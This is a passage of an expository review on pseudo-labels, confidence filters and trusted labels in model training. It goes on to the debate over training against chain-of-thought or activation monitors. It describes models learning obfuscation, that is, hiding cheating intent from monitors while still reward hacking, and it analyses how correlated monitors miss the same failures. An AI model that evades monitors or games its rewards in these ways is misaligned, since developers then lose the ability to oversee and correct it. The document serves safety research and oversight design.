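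The students attribute these results to how much "gradient access" the policy had to the probe. The term is misleading, since no gradient passed through the probe even when its score was the whole reward. A simpler explanation is that the program's check prevented wrong answers from earning a high reward. Both methods need a way to check answers during training, so neither would work without changes on a task where the probe is the only signal.

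The third proposal is to use the probe's estimate only as a baseline. Reinforcement learning subtracts a baseline from the reward to make updates less noisy, and GRPO uses the group average for this. If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and the other responses to a problem have an average probe score of 0.6, a correct response gets an advantage of 0.4 and a wrong one gets −0.6. With an average score of 0.9, the advantages would be 0.1 and −0.9. The gap between them is 1 either way, so the policy gains nothing by raising the probe's score. An inaccurate probe would make training noisier, but on average it would not change which responses training favors.

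The students wrote the code for this but did not run the comparison. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) develops a related method, using a linear probe to estimate expected reward from the policy's activations. In a test on Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.83 with the values it was meant to predict, and none of the larger probes did better. The method refits the probe during training, so the estimates can follow the changing policy.

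## Confidence filters and the use of a few trusted labels

In the student project, a probe that failed as a reward was still good at choosing between answers. This suggests a more modest use for an internal signal, which is to decide which self-labelled items are good enough to train on. The usual tool is a confidence threshold. Suppose a model labels 1,000 items, gets 700 right, and a threshold splits them like this:

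| Items | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Kept | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Discarded | 200 | 200 | 50% |

The filter removes two thirds of the errors, but the 100 that remain are the ones to which the model assigns the highest confidence. A higher threshold would remove some of them, along with more of the right answers. It can't remove an error that has the same confidence as the model's most confident right answers without removing those answers too. The right answers that pass the filter are also the least useful for training, since the model already gives them with high probability.

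Reviewing all 400 discarded items would uncover 200 errors, but it would miss the 100 errors in the items kept for training. Estimating how many errors the kept items contain requires checking a random sample of them. A sample of 60 would contain about ten errors.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Confidence filters often rely on agreement among samples. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked 100 trivia questions of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then had them answer each question three more times. After they dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek had nine errors and Sonnet had eight. DeepSeek repeated four of its errors in all three extra answers, and Sonnet repeated two. A filter that kept only unanimous answers would have let these six errors through.

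The counts are too small to give a reliable rate. Agreement was also a weaker sign of correctness than the confidence each model stated in words. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, compared with 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence. This is partly because three extra answers allow only four agreement scores, so many right and wrong answers tie.

However, stated confidence is awkward to use with a threshold. Meyer and colleagues asked the models to rate the same answers again in different but equivalent words. The ratings of 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 just because the wording had changed.

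### Copying the majority or learning from disagreement

A filter's effect also depends on how training uses the items that pass. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, combined one filter with two training methods and got opposite results. The task was to identify attributes of products in an online shop, such as the pattern on a suitcase, from photographs. Kulkarni first trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on 627 labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and it reached an accuracy of 0.751. The model then generated seven answers for each attribute of up to 5,000 unlabelled products. If at least four answers agreed, the shared answer became the pseudo-label.

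In self-training, the model learned to reproduce the answers that matched the pseudo-label. With DPO, it learned to prefer a randomly chosen matching answer over each answer that differed from the pseudo-label. The test used 7,145 human-checked labels.

| Unlabelled products | Self-training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| 1,000 | 0.785 | 0.816 |
| 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.836 |
| 3,000 | 0.730 | 0.840 |
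| 4,000 | 0.731 | 0.852 |
| 5,000 | 0.665 | 0.857 |

Self-training improved the model with 1,000 products but made it worse with 5,000. Kulkarni suggests that a small model's seven answers are nearly identical, so fine-tuning on them concentrates probability on the same few tokens and reinforces early mistakes.

The arithmetic of the two methods suggests another reason. DPO needs a rejected response, so an item with seven matching answers produces no pairs at all. If self-training copies every matching answer, the two methods weight the items in opposite ways:

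| Matching answers | Answers copied in self-training | Pairs in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 3 |

Self-training gives the most weight to unanimous errors, which DPO skips. DPO still learns from wrong majorities of four to six, but it concentrates on items where the model is undecided. Unlike plain fine-tuning, it also compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model.

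The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It reports self-training only at the 50% threshold, the best of the four that Kulkarni tried with DPO. At 80%, DPO's accuracy was 0.825. A stricter threshold might have helped self-training by removing doubtful labels, but it would also have raised the share of unanimous items in the data.

### When confident errors did little harm

Confident errors are less dangerous when they can't change the model that produces the labels. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) keeps the model's weights frozen and builds an external memory of short instructions for single reasoning steps, along with small networks that learn when to use each one. The system learns only from questions where the model's sampled answers agree, and treats the agreed answer as correct.

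With GPT-4.1-mini, 17 of the 30 questions on AIME 2025 passed this filter, and the agreed answer was right for 13 of them. Tong and Gong then trained the small networks on only those 13 questions. Accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 60.3% when the four questions with wrong answers were included. This difference is well within the variation between runs.

They point out that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful steps. In a manual rating, steps from the confidently wrong questions still scored 1.40 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 1.85 for the others. The frozen weights probably also limit the harm. The filter uses the model's initial answers, which the memory doesn't affect, so a wrong label on one question can't make the model more confident on the next. Four errors might do more harm in training that updates the weights.

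### Which labels are worth buying

Majority-vote training does update the policy, whose accuracy typically rises and then falls. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the fall. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for two passes through DAPO-17k. When they used the answer key to mask every problem the majority got wrong, training remained stable.

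On the problems left after masking, a majority vote gives the same rewards as an answer key. The masked run was therefore ordinary supervised training on problems the model could already solve fairly often. The run helps identify the cause of collapse, but it isn't a practical remedy because it needs a label for every problem.

Wilson and colleagues found that wrong labels barely changed the direction of the update, which may seem to conflict with this result. But their training runs lasted only 20 steps, while two passes through DAPO-17k take about 540. Errors that nearly cancel at first could become more alike over the longer run.

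Wang and colleagues then asked which labels a developer with a limited budget should buy. Their measure, the corrective advantage gap, compares the advantages that a problem's rollouts get from the pseudo-label with those they would get from the true answer. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a wrong answer wins with four votes out of eight:

| Correct answers among the other four | Gap |
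|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.70 |
| 2 | 5.02 |
| 3 | 5.33 |

A trusted label is most useful when some rollouts are correct but the majority answer is wrong. If the majority is right, adding the label changes nothing. If no rollout is correct, the true label sets every advantage to zero, which prevents a harmful update, but discarding the problem would do the same without a label.

The gap also has a geometric meaning. In the simplest case, where the responses affect the parameters independently and equally strongly, the cosine between the correct update and the pseudo-label's update is

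1 − gap²/(2G)

where G is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, a gap of 5.02 gives −0.58, so the pseudo-label pushes the model partly backwards. When the responses' effects are less even, the gap is a less reliable guide to the direction.

### A filter that reads activations

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, has to predict it. Two small neural networks read the policy's last-layer activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of each response. They also take in the length of the responses and how the votes were split. Each batch goes through these steps:

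1. One network estimates the probability that each majority answer is right. The problems with the highest estimates keep their pseudo-labels, and CARE multiplies their advantages by the estimated probability.
2. For the remaining problems, the other network estimates how many of the outvoted answers are correct. This gives an expected gap.
3. The developer buys true answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to the budget.
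4. Training ignores all the other problems.
5. The purchased labels become training data for both networks.

With a budget of 20%, the 4-billion-parameter model trains on about 16 pseudo-labels and 13 true labels from each batch of 64 problems and ignores the other 35. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote only | 20% true labels, random | 20% true labels, CARE | All true labels |
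|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Getting trusted labels for randomly chosen examples and using majority votes as pseudo-labels for the rest did no better than using majority votes alone. Training on only those trusted labels worked better than adding the pseudo-labels, so the wrong pseudo-labels did more harm than the right ones did good. The pseudo-labels that CARE selected did help, since accuracy fell when the researchers removed them.

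For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, CARE matched full supervision with a budget of 40% and exceeded it with 80%. Even 20% of DAPO-17k is about 3,500 true answers per pass, so these budgets are not small. The stated goal is to maximize the accuracy of the best checkpoint, and finding that checkpoint also requires labelled problems.

On a set of logic puzzles, the same model scored 21.0% with CARE, 20.9% with all the true labels and 3.6% with majority votes alone. CARE kept no pseudo-labels in this test, so its success came entirely from choosing which problems to label and discarding the rest.

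The activation filter's errors are harder to assess. The filter was less accurate for the smallest model, so pseudo-labels are kept for only a tenth of that model's mathematics problems, compared with a quarter for the larger models. None of the ablations removes only the activations, so much of the filter's accuracy might come from the vote split and response lengths.

The filter also gets almost no feedback on the answers it rates as reliable once its choices are no longer close to random. This is because CARE requests labels only for problems that the first network rates as unreliable, and that network learns only from those labels. In the opening example, CARE would check the 100 confident errors last. Spending part of the labeling budget on a random sample of the problems rated as reliable would fix this and provide an estimate of the filter's error rate.

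Training puts little direct pressure on the model to raise the filter's reliability estimate. All the rollouts for a problem share one estimate, so raising it gives none of them an advantage over the others. But training can still reward rollouts that agree on a wrong answer.

### A separately trained verifier

Trusted labels can also teach a second model to judge solutions. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, using 200 labelled mathematics problems and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model attempted the problems, and the answer key showed which solutions were correct. A second copy of the model then learned to label solutions as true or false. It judged the first model's solutions to 100,000 unlabelled problems, and the first model trained on the ones it accepted with the most confidence.

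| Training data | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 200 | 26.6% |
| The same, plus all the model's own solutions | 100,200 | 25.6% |
| The same 200, plus every accepted solution | 34,931 | 27.4% |
| The same 200, plus the most confidently accepted ones | 3,111 | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 3,000 | 30.6% |

With the verifier, 200 labels seem to be almost as useful as 3,000. But the test had only 500 problems, so the improvement from 26.6% to 30.1% is about 18 problems and could be partly due to chance. The method also needs more than 200 labels, because it used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training.

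Kato and colleagues assume that judging a solution is easier than producing one. The 200 labelled problems must also resemble the other 100,000, or the verifier will have to judge kinds of mistakes that were absent from its training data. The verifier shares a base model with the solver, so it may make some of the same mistakes. But unlike the solver's own confidence, it is trained on ground truth about where the solver goes wrong, so it can reject a confident error if the labelled problems included similar ones. It also judges the solutions only once, before the solver trains on them, so the solver can't adapt to it over many rounds.

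Ranking solutions by the probability of the verifier's verdict hardly improved their accuracy, but keeping the 10% with the lowest entropy improved it sharply. The two rankings would be identical if the verifier assigned probability only to "true" and "false", so the difference must come from the probability it assigns to other words. It isn't obvious why that should help identify correct solutions.

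### Correcting the average error

A trusted sample can correct pseudo-labels on average, without identifying which ones are wrong. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start from a small set of items that have both true labels and pseudo-labels, and a large set that has only pseudo-labels. In a simplified version of their method, each training step uses the update

P_large + a × (T_small − P_small)

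P_large is the average update from the pseudo-labels on the large set. T_small and P_small are the average updates from the true labels and the pseudo-labels on the small set, so the difference between them estimates the bias that the pseudo-labels add to the update. With a = 1, the correction is right on average but noisy, because it comes from few items. With a = 0, the full bias remains.

If the large set is big enough for its own noise to be negligible, the best compromise is

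a = B² / (B² + D/n)

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of trusted items and D measures how much the correction varies from item to item. With B = 0.2 and D = 1, the best value of a is 0.29 for 10 trusted items, 0.67 for 50 and 0.95 for 500. The full method has a formula of the same form. It also adjusts the weight of the large set, and it tunes both numbers during training.

In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO on about 58,000 preference pairs, 5% of which had true labels. The model trained with ABC-Align picked the preferred response in 72% of held-out pairs. Pooling true labels and pseudo-labels without a correction gave 67%, and training on the true labels alone gave 64%. Even when 30% of the pairs had true labels, training on those alone reached only 68%.

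The pseudo-labels in that experiment were true labels with 10% flipped at random. A model's own errors are seldom so random, and systematic errors do more damage. Another experiment trained reward models with pseudo-labels from other models. One of these models was untrained and agreed with human preferences 50% of the time, which is chance. ABC-Align still reached 71% with its pseudo-labels, compared with 66% for the true labels alone. Such pseudo-labels should contain almost no information about human preferences, so part of the method's advantage may have another cause, such as smaller or steadier updates.

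The correction assumes that the trusted items are a random sample from the same population as the rest. If pseudo-labels are 90% right on the trusted items but 60% right elsewhere, the method will correct far too little. The labels that CARE obtains would be unsuitable without reweighting, because CARE is designed to pick problems on which the vote is likely to be wrong.

Self-labelling would add another problem, which these experiments avoid because the model being trained never supplies the pseudo-labels. A policy that trains repeatedly on the trusted items will eventually get them right. Its pseudo-labels will then match the true labels on those items, and the estimated bias will shrink toward zero even if the policy still makes the same mistakes on everything else. Keeping some trusted items out of training would reveal the problem.

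### Verified reasoning as an anchor for self-certainty

Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, use trusted examples to steady a self-certainty reward. They designed their method, HyTuning, for fields such as cybersecurity, where expert labels are scarce and confident mistakes are costly. In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 questions with verified reasoning and 3,000 without. On nearly all of the unlabelled questions, self-certainty is the only reward. On the verified ones, HyTuning combines two objectives:

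w × (self-certainty) + (1 − w) × (imitation of the verified reasoning)

The weight w depends on how the model's confidence in its final answer changes as it reasons. A program measures the log-probability of that answer after each reasoning step, then averages the changes between steps, counting any decrease as zero. If the answer's probability goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8, the average is 0.69. A higher average gives a higher w, up to a cap.

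The idea is that sound reasoning should gradually build support for its conclusion. If the model's confidence never increases, w is zero and the verified reasoning is used instead. But w comes from the model's own confidence, so a steady build-up toward a wrong answer also gets a high weight. Wavering can score higher than steady progress. For example, a probability that goes from 0.2 to 0.8, back to 0.2 and up to 0.8 again gives an average of 0.92. When four experts rated samples of the reasoning, low scores tended to indicate poorly supported conclusions, but high scores did not reliably indicate good ones.

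HyTuning raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 39.8% to 54.1%. Training only to imitate the 100 verified examples gave 47.8%, and training only on self-certainty gave 49.4%. The weighting was important, since combining the two objectives in fixed equal shares did worse than leaving out the imitation.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the model's most confident answers were right, using a measure of confidence that training had not rewarded. On a test of 500 cybersecurity questions, 4 of the 25 most confident answers were wrong. That is 16%, compared with 27% for the whole test, so confidence did help to identify correct answers. But accepting only the most confident 5% of answers without checking them would mean accepting about one wrong answer in six. The researchers say that HyTuning should not replace human review.

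The method assumes that what the model learns from 100 verified examples carries over to 3,000 unverified questions. The weight w can't ensure this, because it applies only to questions that have a target to imitate. About 150 of the unverified questions get placeholder targets to guard against overfitting, but these targets contain no ground truth. On the rest, a confident error earns the same reward as a confident correct answer.

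All these methods also treat the trusted labels as correct, though some may be wrong. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, automatic scoring against the answer key marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers as wrong, but a manual check found that four were right. The answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam singles titles, for instance, when he won eight. Such mistakes are especially harmful to methods that look for disagreement between the model and the labels. If the model confidently gives the right answer and the label is wrong, the method treats the answer as a confident error and trains the model against it.

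### Checks that need no labels

Some answers can be checked without an answer key. In the number puzzle Countdown, as in the student project's problems, finding an expression that reaches the target may take many attempts, but checking one takes only arithmetic.

He et al. consider such checks more promising than confidence for long training runs, because a compiler's results don't become less reliable as the model changes. A check still has to cover everything that matters. A program that checks Countdown answers must confirm that the expression uses the given numbers, or the model could just write the target number. Software tests are harder to make complete, since code can pass all of them and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include.

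In their own Countdown experiment, He and colleagues used self-verification, in which the model proposes a solution and is rewarded if it then judges that solution correct. They regard the results as preliminary evidence that rewards based on checking can avoid the limits of confidence-based rewards. This is plausible because evaluating an expression is much easier than finding the right one, so a model that fails to find a solution may still be reliable at checking one.

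But the verdict still comes from the model, so it is a pseudo-label like the others. Suppose the model generates 1,000 expressions, of which 100 are right, and its checks are 95% accurate on both right and wrong ones. It accepts 95 right expressions and 45 wrong ones, so about a third of the rewards go to wrong expressions. If some kinds of wrong expression are more likely to pass than others, training will make those kinds more common.

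A program that evaluated the same expressions would reward none of the 45. Even if the program weren't used in training, it could measure how often the model approves a wrong answer and show whether that rate rises. This is easy on Countdown, but for a task that no program can check, measuring the rate requires trusted labels.

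## Which measures to keep out of training: the dispute and the proposed rules

No program can check for lies and other misconduct the way a program can check Countdown answers. Developers instead rely on monitors that read the model's written reasoning or its activations. Researchers disagree about whether it is ever acceptable to train the model on what those monitors find.

### The most forbidden technique

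The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train a model only on its output (X), never on the method the model used to produce it (M) or the technique they use to analyze that method (T).

His reason is that the developer uses T to tell when the model is misbehaving. Training on T favors anything that improves its readings. That can be better behaviour, but it can also be obfuscation, which is a change in the model's text or activations that makes a monitor miss behaviour that is still there. Obfuscation leaves the developer unable to monitor the model where oversight matters most. The argument predates the name. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which defends such training only under certain conditions, quotes a 2022 version by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

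Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They found that penalizing signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide its intent and keep cheating.

Mowshowitz also warns that a developer can indirectly make a monitor ineffective, even without including its score in the reward. Suppose a model has found 100 ways to cheat on its programming tests, and a monitor detects 90 of them. If the developer fixes only those 90, the model can still cheat in the other 10 ways, and the monitor will detect none of it. The OpenAI researchers had not seen this happen but considered it possible.

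Companies also have reasons to break the rule. Mowshowitz points out that training away suspicious reasoning immediately makes a model look better, that shorter reasoning costs less, and that users like to read it. If users rate responses after reading the reasoning, training on their ratings also influences the reasoning.

The reason for the rule also applies beyond interpretability. The rule permits a majority-vote reward because it uses only final answers, but training on that reward can still remove the disagreement that a reviewer would otherwise see as a warning. Training on a probe for a property that nobody monitors, however, may weaken oversight very little.

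### How reasoning text differs from activations

Reasoning text, also called the chain of thought (CoT), is what a model writes before its final answer. People can read it without a probe or labelled examples. It is also part of the rollout, so each reinforcement learning update changes the probability of its words. If training penalizes sentences that describe a plan to cheat, the model can stop writing them and still cheat, as long as it doesn't need to write the plan down to carry it out. A better text monitor wouldn't help then, because the evidence is no longer in the text.

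Some researchers consider it less harmful to train on a probe than on a text monitor, because a developer can train many probes on different data and layers, keep some out of training, and fit new ones afterwards. They add that human auditors weren't reading the activations anyway, since people can't read them directly. But a probe used as a reward also changes what the model writes, as the lie-detector experiments showed, so it can make text monitors less reliable too.

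Reasoning text may become less useful even if nobody trains on it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning looked like. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Models that predict text better also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

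Keeping the text out of training is not enough, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could deceive without writing its deception down. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made this point in response to the 2025 study, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

Training may be able to make a model's reasoning text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the reasoning reveals about what comes next. Suppose half of a model's responses are harmful. Reasoning that looks the same before harmful and harmless responses carries 0 bits of information about which kind will follow. Reasoning that allows a correct guess nine times out of ten carries about 0.53 bits, and reasoning that always allows one carries 1 bit.

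This is a form of self-labelling, since it needs neither labels nor a monitor. In principle, a private code would also earn the full reward. If the model began its reasoning with "Well" before every harmful response and "So" before every harmless one, the reasoning would carry 1 bit, but a reader who didn't know the code would learn nothing. A high reward therefore doesn't prove that the text has become easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested this separately. Monitorability improved in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them because of training against a monitor. In models without such damage, text monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses.

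### The case for training on internals

Some interpretability researchers think the blanket ban is a mistake. In 2026, one of them defended research on training with internal signals, but did not claim that companies should already use such methods on their most capable models.

Defenders of training on a model's internals point out that all training uses imperfect proxies for what developers want. Developers accept this when they train on behaviour, and whether training on internals is worse is still an open empirical question. Internals might also help with goals that are hard to specify in terms of behaviour. For example, a reward based only on a model's answer can't distinguish a model that answers honestly because it is honest from one that gives the same answer because it has worked out that someone is watching.

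Training also tends to favor the easiest way to earn reward. A model can lower a deception probe's score by being honest or by deceiving in a way the probe misses. If honesty is easy to learn, the probe only has to be harder to fool than honesty is to learn, but if the model can succeed only by deceiving, the probe has to resist every method of evading it. This may be one reason why a probe reward worked in the hallucination experiment, where honest retractions were easy, and failed in the student project, where orderly writing was easier than solving more problems.

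The defence also argues that the risk depends on what the probe detects. Training a model with a probe for cluttered code is unlikely to harm a lie detector, but using a probe for reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) might, because cheating and deception may share features in the model's activations.

Critics reply that developers need interpretability as a held-out test. If training on behaviour teaches a model to misbehave undetected, a developer can examine its reasoning. If the reasoning has become unreliable too, the developer can still check the activations. But if the developer trains on the activations and the bad signs disappear, there is nothing left to check that would show whether the model has improved or its activations have become misleading.

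The defender answered that many tools can use activations, and a model that fools one linear probe may not fool a more complex probe or a probe for a related concept. The defender also doubted that interpretability was good enough to serve as a test, because there was no trustworthy lie detector and Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its published safety assessments. That objection is now somewhat weaker, because by October 2026 activation probes formed the first layer of the internal monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

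The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. One critic expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone shows that it causes obfuscation, and says the burden should be reversed. The defender thinks outside researchers could easily test for obfuscation, and sees this as a reason to do more research. A test would still have to show that the obfuscation damages a tool people need.

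### Goodfire's commercial plans

Part of the dispute concerns Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination experiment. Its long-term aim, which it calls "intentional design", is to use interpretability to predict what a model will learn from a piece of data, and then to change what the model learns. Goodfire says it isn't attached to any individual technique.

Critics fear that Goodfire will sell this service to the companies that build the most capable models. The defender, who had spoken with people at the company, doubted that this was the main plan and pointed to its scientific clients. One critic asked where else investors could expect more than $1.2 billion in future profits to come from. The defender suggested that profits could come from scientific discoveries and customers who train open models, and that investors are willing to make speculative bets.

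They also disagreed about how hard the method would be to adopt. The defender expected that using internals would complicate the highly optimized training software at large companies, so the companies would bother only for a major gain. A critic estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days of work. The defender conceded that this version would be fairly annoying to build rather than very annoying, and added that a conventional reward model is much like a probe, since it computes a score from a network's last layer. Engineering difficulty alone therefore seems unlikely to keep probes out of large training runs.

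One Goodfire approach splits each training update into parts with recognizable meanings and applies only the wanted parts, rather than using a probe as a reward. Critics object that this is safe only if the developer can interpret every part correctly, because otherwise unwanted behaviour can develop in the parts that nobody understands.

Goodfire also offers probes for oversight, and its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect cheating in real time. A customer who used the same probe as both a reward and a monitor would weaken the monitor's evidence, so each probe's purpose would need to be settled before training begins.

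### Training on some measures and keeping others

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, has proposed a rule that would let developers train on some measures of good behaviour as long as they keep others, and anything similar to those others, out of training. The rule doesn't ban training on any particular type of measure, so a developer could train on a probe and keep the reasoning text as a test, or do the reverse.

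Researchers who have developed this idea add three conditions. First, the developer must know how closely the training measures and the held-out ones are related, because they can share blind spots from the start, or start out different and then both deteriorate when the developer trains on one of them. Second, the training method should put only indirect pressure on the activations. Third, the model should be able to earn the reward honestly without much difficulty.

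In the hallucination experiment, the training measure and the test were closely related because the same outside model labelled the probes' data and graded the results. Keeping a second probe out of training would not have solved this problem if its labels had come from the same model.

According to the defence, a probe that the developer refits every 100 steps is more worrying than a frozen one, because each refit removes one way for the model to evade the probe. Many refits could favour activations that no simple probe can read. If the probe stays frozen, a new probe trained afterwards is more likely to work.

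A stricter proposal would require any company that trains a model on interpretability measures to evaluate and publish the version from before that training, and to trust the new version no more than the earlier one. This keeps an uncontaminated model for comparison. But the earlier version's test results can't show what the extra training changed, so testing the new version still requires a measure that training has not affected.

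### What a second monitor adds

The value of a held-out monitor depends on which cases it misses. Suppose monitors A and B each miss 10% of bad responses. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same responses, both miss 10%, and B adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each monitor and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table shows the result for 1,000 bad responses.

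| Correlation ρ | Missed by both | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The last column matters most after training. Suppose a developer trains on monitor A until the only bad responses left are the kind A misses. If the correlation between the two monitors' misses is 0.5, B catches only 45% of them, down from 90% before training, although nobody trained on B and B itself hasn't changed. Even if the misses were independent, B would catch no more than 90%.

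This calculation assumes that training only makes A's existing misses more common. The model might also learn new kinds of bad response that neither monitor had encountered, and the original correlation is weak evidence about those.

### Measuring the dependence after training

Before training, a developer can run both monitors on responses that people have already identified as bad. If both miss the same 2 responses out of 100, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of shared misses runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Independent monitors would give 1%, and strongly correlated ones could give 7%, so 100 examples are too few to tell them apart.

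After training, agreement between the monitors can be misleading evidence. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times. The same method can estimate the number of bad responses: the number that A catches is multiplied by the number that B catches, then divided by the number that both catch. This works only if the monitors are independent. The next table shows the results for 1,000 bad responses when each monitor still catches 900.

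| Correlation ρ | Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 855 | 945 | 2 | 55 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 100 |

As the two monitors become more alike, more bad responses get past both of them, but the estimate of how many do so falls. A developer who sees only the flagged responses would therefore be most reassured when the second monitor catches nothing that the first one misses.

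Finding the bad responses that both monitors miss requires ground truth from another source. Experts could review a random sample of responses, including ones that neither monitor flagged, but as with retraining a probe, they would have to read a great many to find enough bad ones. A developer could instead plant known bad responses, for example by training another model to misbehave. This easily produces many cases, but they may not resemble the bad responses that remain after training.

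A third option is for the developer to do a trial run, training on monitor A in a setting where a program can check the truth and measuring how much monitor B deteriorates. This directly tests whether the two monitors fail together under training, though the result may not carry over from an easy case, such as cheating on programming tests, to a harder one, such as lying about facts.

### What the companies say and do

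The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade as AI develops. The leading companies depend on these methods to different degrees, and they describe their practice more clearly for reasoning text than for activations.

OpenAI's researchers recommended in 2025 that developers not put strong optimization pressure on reasoning text. OpenAI now calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the documents in which it argues that a model is safe enough to develop or use. In its October account of the monitoring system, OpenAI also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitors. The nonprofit Redwood Research credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, but one critic objects that OpenAI's deliberative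 alignment, which teaches models to reason about written safety rules, also shapes reasoning text.

Anthropic has disclosed several lapses. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes three cases:

- In about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error let the reward function read the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
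- An earlier error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training.
- Claude Opus 4's reasoning was open to the reward as well, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether avoiding this was a priority.

The larger error should have been easy to find. If 8% of episodes have a fault, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood Research therefore suggests an automated test, in which a program replaces only the reasoning in a finished episode and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting it. The test would also work for other measures meant to stay out of training, though it can't detect indirect pressure, such as developers fixing some known ways to cheat and not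 others.

It isn't clear how much damage these errors did. Redwood Research guesses that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, mainly because Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its answers, rather than because of these errors. Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so training on answers also shapes the reasoning. If that is right, a company could change how much the reasoning reveals even if the reward function never reads it. Redwood also warns that later models could inherit some of the problem if they learn from an affected model's reasoning.

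In Redwood's view, the lapses are less serious because Anthropic relied little on reasoning text in the risk assessment it published at the time. But Anthropic's next assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, did depend on related evidence. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), part of the evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, and many of the report's other claims would fail if this one did.

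Mowshowitz also applies the idea of a held-out test to the report, which examines eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Ruling these out would be better evidence about unforeseen dangers if Anthropic hadn't designed its defences with the same eight in mind.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving practical safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Nanda and Engels also co-authored the study by Wong that used a probe to adjust rewards. This work fits the view that whether to train on internals is an empirical question, but a research agenda doesn't determine what the company may do with its commercial models.

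### What training on activations could cost

Activations become more important as reasoning text reveals less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This weakens a premise of the August risk report, at least for the newer model. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

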